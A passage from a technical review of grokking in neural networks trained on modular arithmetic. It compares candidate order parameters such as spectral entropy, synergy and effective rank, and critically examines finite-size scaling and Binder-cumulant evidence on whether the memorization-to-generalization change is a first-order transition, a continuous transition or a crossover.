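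Lead times also depend on how a study defines the step at which grokking occurs. Mehendale and Chopra use the first step with 95% test accuracy, whereas *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires 98% in three consecutive evaluations. A stricter definition can add hundreds of steps to a measure's apparent lead time.

The effective rank of a weight matrix, which is roughly the number of directions it uses, changes later. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the effective rank of the matrix leading into the neuron layer fell fastest about 900 steps after accuracy reached 95%. To test whether this compression causes generalization, they limited the rank from the start. A limit of 32 directions barely changed the average time to generalize, which was 14,350 steps compared with 14,100 for a control with the same parameterization. Tighter limits delayed generalization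 or made it less reliable, and limits on the embedding prevented it in 15 of 20 runs. These results don't rule out that compression helps later in training, because a limit from the start could also obstruct the search for a solution.

The timing of the compression depends on the architecture. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that a transformer without normalization layers had completed 87% of its embedding compression by the time it generalized. Adding normalization reduced this to 25%. Two fully connected networks with slightly different weight norms had effective ranks of 46 and 48 when they generalized, but these fell to 42 and 12 with further training. Measurements taken when accuracy rises can therefore miss a large difference between the final states.

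In modular addition, a natural candidate for an order parameter is a score for how closely each neuron's weights follow a single wave. Mehendale and Chopra found that this score rose before accuracy did, but it also rose in networks that had to memorize random answers, so a rise doesn't show that a network will generalize. The score also rose in seven transformers that did not generalize, but this is weaker evidence because six of them may have stopped training too early. Those six trained for only 25,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3, and Yang's similar transformers needed more steps than that to generalize at either value. The rise in the score may therefore have been an early sign of a transition, and the runs ended before it happened.

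### Synergy between groups of neurons

Restricted and excluded loss require knowledge of the circuit. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, propose a measure that doesn't. For $n$ variables, the O-information is

$$\Omega = (n-2)\,H(Z) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[H(Z_j) - H(Z_{-j})\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, $Z$ stands for all the variables together and $Z_{-j}$ for all except the $j$th. Three copies of one random bit give $\Omega = 1$, which means redundancy. Two independent bits and a third that shows whether they differ give $\Omega = -1$. Any two of these bits contain no information about each other, but together they determine the third, which is called synergy.

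Clauw and colleagues trained five two-layer networks with 250 ReLU neurons on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. They sorted the neurons into 10 groups with similar activity and searched all combinations of groups for the lowest and highest O-information. With a weight decay of 0.1, synergy first rose while redundancy fell, then both dropped, and later both rose quickly. Test accuracy increased in the next phase, while synergy was falling. With a weight decay of 2, the intermediate drop disappeared and the networks generalized right after the first rise in synergy.

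Synergy peaks before generalization, but because it rises and then falls, its value doesn't identify the final state. The estimate also misses some interactions it is meant to detect, because Clauw and colleagues calculate entropies with a Gaussian model that depends only on correlations between pairs of variables. In the example with the third bit, all these correlations are zero, so their estimate would find no synergy.

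They suggest that an early synergy peak predicts grokking, because networks with a weight decay of 10 or 50 had lower synergy and never grokked. But at their stated learning rate of 0.03, a weight decay of 10 removes 30% of every weight at each step, and a weight decay of 50 reverses every weight's sign. A better comparison would be with networks that memorize normally but never generalize.

Clauw and colleagues also trained the most synergistic neurons alone, with all others set to zero. At a weight decay of 2, this smaller network generalized in fewer epochs than the full one. But the neurons left out did not perform much worse when trained alone, so the experiment is only weak evidence that synergy causes generalization. Clauw and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

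### Spectral entropy and an attempt to prevent its fall

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, propose an order parameter based on the activity just before the output layer. For 512 training examples, they calculate the covariance matrix of this activity, which has $d = 128$ dimensions. If $p_k$ is the share of the total variance along the matrix's $k$th principal direction, the normalized spectral entropy is

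$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\ln d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_k \ln p_k .$$

The measure $\tilde H$ is 1 if the activity spreads equally over all $d$ directions and 0 if it lies along a single one. The effective number of directions is $d^{\tilde H}$.

In ten one-layer transformers trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 97, entropy had fallen from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 when test accuracy reached 99%, at step 14,360 on average. This corresponds to a fall from about 44 effective directions to 19. Entropy then fell slowly by another 0.039.

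Truong and colleagues report that every network's entropy fell below a critical threshold of 0.609 before the network generalized, but 0.609 is the average entropy at the moment of generalization, and individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Since entropy falls steadily, the networks with values above 0.609 must have generalized before they crossed the threshold. The reported lead of 1,020 steps is based on a different criterion, a drop in entropy of more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps. In another task, composing permutations, this drop preceded generalization in only five of ten runs.

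They also use the distance from the threshold to forecast the remaining training time. Their formula explains 54% of the variance, with a typical error of about 3,000 steps. They emphasize a much smaller error of about 4%, but it applies one step before generalization, when predicting "now" would be almost exactly right.

To test for a causal effect, one experiment mixed each example's activity with 10% of another's during training and averaged the loss over the mixed and original activity. All ten networks still generalized, but the average time to do so rose from 14,360 to 19,420 steps ($p = 0.044$). A second experiment also rescaled the weights so that their norm followed its usual course. In that experiment, 28 of 30 networks generalized, after an average of 22,664 steps.

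The experiment shows that mixing delays generalization, but not that it does so by keeping entropy high. Mixing randomly paired examples multiplies the whole covariance matrix by $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, which leaves every $p_k$ unchanged, so mixing can affect entropy only indirectly, by changing what the network learns. If the mixed networks generalized while entropy was still high, generalization doesn't require a fall in entropy. If their entropy fell later than usual, mixing may have slowed the formation of the circuit, which would delay both the fall in entropy and generalization. The second experiment also lacks a group with rescaled weights but no mixing, so it can't separate the effect of rescaling from that of mixing.

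A network can also reach low entropy without generalizing, because entropy measures how concentrated the activity is but not whether it is concentrated on the right pattern. In a fully connected network trained on addition modulo 41, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Truong and colleagues found a clearer difference in Fourier alignment, which tests for the right pattern by correlating the main directions of activity with waves in $x+y$. It rose from 0.12 to about 0.62 in the transformers before they generalized, while a similar measure never exceeded about 0.05 in the fully connected network.

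### The measures side by side

The table includes neuron overlap, the learning coefficient and the weight norm, all from earlier sections. When and how each one changes can differ in other networks.

| Measure | What it measures | Timing relative to test accuracy | Jump or drift | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | loss with only the key frequencies | before | drifts down | transformers, modulo 97 and 113 |
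| Excluded loss | training loss without the key frequencies | before (113), with (97) | drifts up | transformers, modulo 97 and 113 |
| Gini coefficient | concentration of the weights on few frequencies | mostly with | drifts, then rises steeply | transformer, modulo 113 |
| Single-wave score | how closely neurons follow one wave | before, but also without generalization | drifts up | squaring network and transformer, modulo 97 |
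| Effective rank | directions a weight matrix uses | mostly after | steep fall in the transformer, slow drift in the squaring network | transformer and squaring network, modulo 97 |
| Synergy | information that neuron groups hold only jointly | before | rises, then falls | ReLU network, modulo 97 |
| Spectral entropy | spread of the final activity | before | drifts down, faster near the end | transformer, modulo 97 |
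| Fourier alignment | match between the activity and waves in the sum | before | drifts up | transformer, modulo 97 |
| Neuron overlap | alignment of a neuron with the target | no comparison over time | separate groups in the long-run distribution | two-layer erf network |
| Learning coefficient | simplicity of the solution | with | rises, then falls | squaring network, modulo 53 |
| Weight norm | overall size of the weights | before and with | drifts down, then falls steeply | transformer, modulo 113 |

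### Smooth change in a single run

Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking comes from gradual amplification of the circuit rather than a sudden shift. Their measurements support this as a description of training, since the circuit grew steadily during the plateau. This growth counts against the idea that the whole network sits in a metastable state until it escapes.

A smooth curve over training time is not evidence for or against a first-order transition in the long-run distribution, and neither is a steep one, because the control parameter stays fixed during a run. An optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001 typically changes each weight by about a thousandth or less per step, so any smooth function of the weights changes gradually, even while the network is crossing a barrier.

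Averages can also hide jumps. If neurons switched one after another from an unspecialized to a specialized state, restricted loss could still fall smoothly because it depends on all of them. Tracking each neuron separately would reveal the switches. But if neurons form two groups at one moment in training, one group may just be still growing while the other has finished. Two groups that persist after training has reached its long-run distribution are much better evidence of competing states.

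The same test applies to whole networks. An experimenter could train many networks at each of several training fractions, wait until the order parameter settles, and check whether its final values form two separate groups. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some jumps in language models remain when the metric changes, appearing as two-peaked distributions across random seeds. Two peaks found at one system size could merge or move further apart at larger sizes, so the experimenter would need to repeat the test at several sizes.

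Comparing grokking runs of different sizes requires varying the training fraction along with the modulus. When Nanda and colleagues trained transformers at modulus 401, still using 30% of the table for training, the models generalized immediately, so there was no delay to compare. Bi and colleagues vary both and measure another order parameter, the spectral head–tail contrast, which they calculate from the network's internal representation of held-out examples.

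## Tests of the transition's order as the problem size grows

A rounded jump and a crossover can look the same in a single steep curve, so physicists use finite-size scaling, which means measuring the same curve in larger and larger systems and tracking how it changes. The textbook free energies from earlier show what to look for. In the table, $N$ is the system size, and "fluctuations" means $N$ times the variance of the order parameter's magnitude $|m|$.

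| | Width of the steep region | Peak of the fluctuations | Distribution in the middle of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | stops shrinking | levels off | one peak |
| Continuous transition | shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ | grows as $\sqrt N$ | one broad peak |
| First-order transition | shrinks as $1/N$ | grows as $N$ | separate peaks with a deepening valley between them |

The last row follows from coexistence. When the free energies are equal, $|m|$ is close to 0 half of the time and close to 1 the other half, so its variance is about 1/4 however large the system is. Lowering $a$ by $4/N$ raises the probability of the outer states from 27% to 73%. Other continuous transitions scale with different powers of $N$.

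A crossover can look like a continuous transition over a wide range of sizes. In the earlier example with a small tilt $h$, the fluctuations at $h = 0.001$ level off at about 26, but only once $N$ reaches the tens of thousands, so an experiment that stopped at $N = 1{,}000$ would show only growth.

Simulations of the strong nuclear force have found both a first-order transition and a crossover. *Lattice QCD* (2014) shows that in a simplified theory without quarks, the peak grows in proportion to the volume, which indicates a first-order transition. *QCD Phase Diagram* (2009) reports that with quarks of realistic mass, the peak's height and width stayed the same after an eightfold change in volume, so the change is a crossover.

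### The Binder cumulant

The Binder cumulant condenses the shape of the distribution into one number:

$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2}.$$

$U = 0$ if $m$ has a Gaussian distribution around zero, and $U = 2/3$ if $m$ is always close to either $+m_0$ or $-m_0$. At a continuous transition, the curves of $U$ for different sizes cross at nearly the same value of the control parameter, which locates the transition.

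At a first-order transition, $U$ also dips below zero. Suppose $m$ is close to ±1 with a small probability $s$ and otherwise has a Gaussian distribution around zero with variance $v$. When $s$ is about equal to $v$, the rare large values contribute only half of $\langle m^2\rangle$ but nearly all of $\langle m^4\rangle$, and

$$U \approx 1 - \frac{1}{12v}.$$

In the textbook example, $v$ is about $1/N$, so the lowest value is about −8 for $N = 100$ and −83 for $N = 1{,}000$.

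A negative dip is strong evidence of a first-order transition only if it keeps deepening in proportion to the size. *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* (2011) called a growing dip in a frustrated magnet "an unambiguous signal of a first-order transition". Later that year, Jin, Sen and Sandvik, in *Ashkin-Teller criticality and pseudo first-order behavior in a frustrated Ising model*, concluded that the transition was continuous at one of the two settings the earlier study had used. They also found negative dips and double peaks in two models that have provably continuous transitions. The absence of a dip does not rule out a first-order transition, since *Finite-size scaling theory of Rényi thermal entropy* (2025) describes a weakly first-order one with no negative values in systems up to 256 sites across.

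### Fifteen primes and fifty seeds

Bi and colleagues applied this method to modular addition. They use the prime $p$ as the size and the training fraction as the control parameter. Their order parameter, the spectral head–tail contrast, describes how concentrated the network's internal activity is on held-out cells. If $r_j$ is the share of the variance along the $j$th principal direction, the contrast is

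$$m = \log\frac{r_1 + \dots + r_5}{r_6 + r_7 + \dots}.$$

It rises when a few directions come to dominate.

They trained two-layer transformers with an internal width of 128 for up to 40,000 steps, using 50 random seeds for each combination of prime and fraction. For each network, they averaged the contrast over the last 1,000 steps. They first used a coarse grid of fractions from 0.15 to 0.80, then used larger primes and a finer grid around the suspected transition.

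| | Coarse grid | Fine grid |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Fraction where the cumulant curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Advantage of growing over saturating fluctuations (AIC) | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest cumulant, extrapolated to infinite $p$ | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

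The contrast rose more steeply with training fraction at larger primes, and the crossings showed no significant drift with size. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which compares model fits while penalizing extra parameters, favored a model in which fluctuations grow as a power of $p$ over one in which they level off. If each prime contributes one data point, the squared errors of the model that levels off were about 2.4 times as large on the coarse grid and 16 times as large on the fine one, although the second figure is based on only six primes.

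The evidence on the order of the transition conflicts. The cumulant became negative at the two largest primes, 307 and 397, as it would at a first-order transition. But in every case Bi and colleagues checked, the distribution of the contrast over the 50 seeds had one peak, whereas a first-order transition would be expected to produce two. They conclude that the change is a transition rather than a crossover and leave its order unresolved. Their attempts to extract critical exponents also failed. Estimates of $1/\nu$, which sets how fast the transition sharpens as the problem size grows, ranged from 0.5 to 3.0.

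### What the cumulant and the fluctuations measure here

In a magnet, symmetry fixes the meaning of $m = 0$, but the contrast is zero when the five leading directions hold exactly half of the variance, where nothing special happens. Adding a constant to the contrast would change the cumulant without changing any network. Bi and colleagues acknowledge the missing symmetry and use the cumulant only as a rough guide.

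If the contrast is always positive, as Bi and colleagues state, $U$ can be negative only when the largest value among the seeds is more than $\sqrt3 + \sqrt2 \approx 3.15$ times the smallest. A single seed out of 50 is enough if its contrast is about 3.7 times that of the others. If the seeds split evenly between two sharp values, $U$ cannot fall below 1/3. The negative values therefore point to a small group of seeds with unusually high contrast. One of the two checks for double peaks required balanced groups, so it would have missed such a minority. Bi and colleagues treat a negative value that weakens after removing the most extreme seeds as inconclusive.

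The extrapolation is also a problem because a straight-line fit in $1/p$ assumes that the dip approaches a finite value, whereas at a first-order transition it should deepen without limit. A finite limit would be more typical of a continuous transition. *The SU(N) Heisenberg model on the square lattice* (2008) reports a similar case in a quantum magnet, where the cumulant was slightly negative and the distribution had one peak. The dip stopped deepening in larger systems, and the paper concludes that the transition is almost certainly continuous.

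The test against a crossover also differs from the standard one, because Bi and colleagues multiply the variance by the number of seeds, which is always 50, instead of by system size. The variance in the textbook first-order example stays at 1/4, so this test would classify it as a crossover. Growth in the variance could come from the logarithm in the contrast, which has no upper limit. When the share of variance outside the five leading directions falls from 1% to 0.1%, the contrast rises from 4.6 to 6.9, although the activity has hardly changed.

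They tested only one kind of crossover, in which the peak is proportional to $1 - e^{-bp}$. This curve can't rise faster than linearly in $p$, so faster growth is evidence against it, even if the growth later stops. Other crossovers behave differently. *The QCD phase diagram for three-flavor Möbius domain-wall fermions* (2026) reports a peak that rises toward a plateau and contrasts it with an earlier simulation in which the peak fell toward one.

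### A boundary that may depend on the step limit

Runs near the boundary are the slowest, so some may have been unfinished after 40,000 steps. Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, show how much such a limit can affect results. They trained 16 networks on addition modulo 113 at each of three training fractions, for at most 40,000 epochs. None generalized at a fraction of 0.25, 11 did at 0.30, and all 16 did at 0.40. The 11 networks all needed more than 30,000 epochs, so none would have generalized at 0.30 within a limit of 30,000, and all 16 might have with a limit above 40,000.

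*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits a power law to the time to generalize in 297 runs. Under this law, halving the training fraction makes that time about four times as long. If the law held at all fractions, the boundary would reflect only the step limit, and allowing ten times as many steps would move the boundary from a fraction of 0.40 to about 0.13.

Such an apparent boundary could even sharpen as the problem size grows. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the time to reach 50% test accuracy varied less between runs at larger moduli, with a relative spread proportional to about $p^{-0.7}$. Combined with the power law for the delay, this would narrow the range of fractions over which only some runs finish in time. Chen and colleagues interpret the trend as the scaling of a continuous transition with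 training time as the control parameter. They report that critical exponents from two methods agree within 10%, but they assume continuous scaling in both and don't test a first-order alternative.

The boundary's location is also puzzling. In the theories of Liu and colleagues and of Tian, the required fraction of the table falls as the table grows. Tian's scaling implies that it falls by a factor of about 2.2 between $p = 149$ and $p = 397$, but the crossings stayed near 0.42. Nanda and colleagues' transformers generalized immediately at a modulus of 401 with only 30% of the table. Either the networks of Bi and colleagues needed more data, or the contrast changes at a different fraction than test accuracy does. Training the same networks for two and four times as long would show whether the boundary depends on training time.

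### More than the size changes

Bi and colleagues kept the network fixed so that only the task would grow, but this makes the network smaller relative to the task. At a training fraction of 0.40, the training set grows from about 1,100 examples at $p = 53$ to 63,000 at $p = 397$, while the number of weights barely changes. With an internal width of 128, the network can also give every number its own independent direction at $p = 127$ but not at $p = 149$. Bi and colleagues expect the network's capacity to interfere only at much larger primes.

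In the modular-addition theory of Rubin and colleagues, the effective interaction $u$ is proportional to $p^2$ for a fixed network and noise level. It would rise about sevenfold between $p = 149$ and $p = 397$, so changing the problem size would also change a control parameter. Under their scaling of the output weights, widening the network in proportion to $p$ would keep $u$ constant.

The amount of training per example changes as well. With batches of 512, 40,000 steps cover each example more than 13,000 times at $p = 53$ but only about 320 times at $p = 397$. The minibatch noise also differs, because a batch at the smallest prime contains nearly half of the training set. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) instead compares eight model sizes, which changes the model's capacity directly.

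### Seeds in place of thermal fluctuations

In Langevin training, the share of time a network spends in each state depends on the free energies, but the share of seeds that end in each state depends on where training starts and how it proceeds. If a high barrier surrounded the memorizing state, all 50 networks could stay there after the generalizing state had become more probable, and their distribution would have one peak despite a first-order transition. Two peaks wouldn't prove coexistence either, since one could consist of networks that needed more time.

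Bi and colleagues also used the same random training set for all 50 seeds at each combination of prime and fraction. This isolates the effect of the seeds, but an unusual training set could shift that combination's point on the curve. The boundary was 0.431 for multiplication and 0.411 for addition in the same analysis. Since multiplication is relabeled addition apart from products with zero, the difference gives some idea of the error.

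Coexistence among the neurons of one network would barely be visible in a comparison across seeds. If each of 512 neurons specialized independently with a probability of one half, the networks would have 256 specialized neurons on average, with a standard deviation of only about 11. Any measure that averages over neurons would therefore have a single narrow peak across seeds. The feedback that produces the mixed phase would reduce the spread further. The theory of Rubin and colleagues thus predicts single-peaked distributions over seeds, and observing them is evidence only against coexistence between whole networks.

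Opus and Lu used another method, from the theory of disordered magnets, to compare whole networks. The overlap between two copies, or replicas, of the same system measures how similar their states are, and the distribution of overlaps can show whether the copies settle into several distinct kinds of state. They preregistered a test of whether this distribution changes shape when networks grok. The order of neurons in a network is arbitrary, so they first had to match the neurons of each pair of networks. Their code reordered the weights but not all the corresponding biases, which changed what the networks computed. A numerical precision check also failed, so the test was inconclusive.

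The spread of the overlaps was about 5.6 times as large after grokking, but the same faulty matching affects this number. A later simulation also showed that the test for multiple peaks had no power to detect changes of the size simulated. Even a valid result couldn't have settled the order of the transition, because it would have come from a single modulus.

### Sweeping the control parameter up and down

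A hysteresis test can add training data to a memorizing network and then remove it. The experimenter should remove examples in the reverse of the order they were added, so that the training set at each data fraction is the same in both directions. Test accuracy should be measured only on examples that are never in the training set, since a network may remember examples after they are removed. The ungrokking experiments of Varma and colleagues cover part of the removal phase, but they reduce the training data in a single step.

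Weight decay is easier to sweep because the data can stay the same. But weaker weight decay also slows training, so the number of steps at each setting should be inversely proportional to the weight decay strength.

Slower cycles help separate hysteresis from ordinary lag. In the textbook continuous example, sweeping four times as slowly roughly halves the lag. In the first-order example without noise, the gap in $a$ never shrinks below 4/3. Noise narrows the gap, but less in larger systems, so the test requires several system sizes and sweep speeds.

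In related experiments, Ersoy and Wiesner (*Geometry of Learning*, 2025) found that networks continuing from earlier training switched at a different weight-decay strength from networks starting with fresh random weights. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) attributes such hysteresis in deep linear networks to how rarely training escapes over a barrier. However, these switches are between not learning a feature and learning it, rather than between memorizing and generalizing. Truong and colleagues predict hysteresis for "anti-grokking", a later collapse of test accuracy while training accuracy stays perfect, but leave checking this prediction to future work.

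### Histograms of neurons at several sizes

To test for coexistence inside a network, an experimenter would measure each neuron separately. In modular addition, the measurement could be the amplitude of the strongest wave in the neuron's weights. Amplitudes pooled over many networks give an estimate of the action, as the overlaps did for Rubin and colleagues. If a hill in the action separates two states, its height should grow in proportion to the problem size, and dividing the action by that size should make the curves for different sizes line up.

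In the cubic-teacher network with input dimension 150, a neuron at the top of the barrier between the two minima is about 1/5 as probable as one at a minimum. This ratio should fall to about 1/25 at dimension 300 and about 1/600 at dimension 600. Rubin and colleagues compared histograms at only one noise level on each side of the transition. Histograms at closely spaced noise levels would show whether the two minima stay equally deep while more neurons specialize, as the mixed phase requires.

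In modular addition, the free-energy barrier between the two states may be too high for neurons to cross in a training run of practical length. The experimenter could then start some networks from memorizing solutions and others from generalizing ones, and train both at the same setting until their histograms stop changing. If the histograms agree and keep two peaks at every size, neurons in the two states coexist. If they never agree, the starting point still determines the result, and the histograms can't show which state has the lower free energy.
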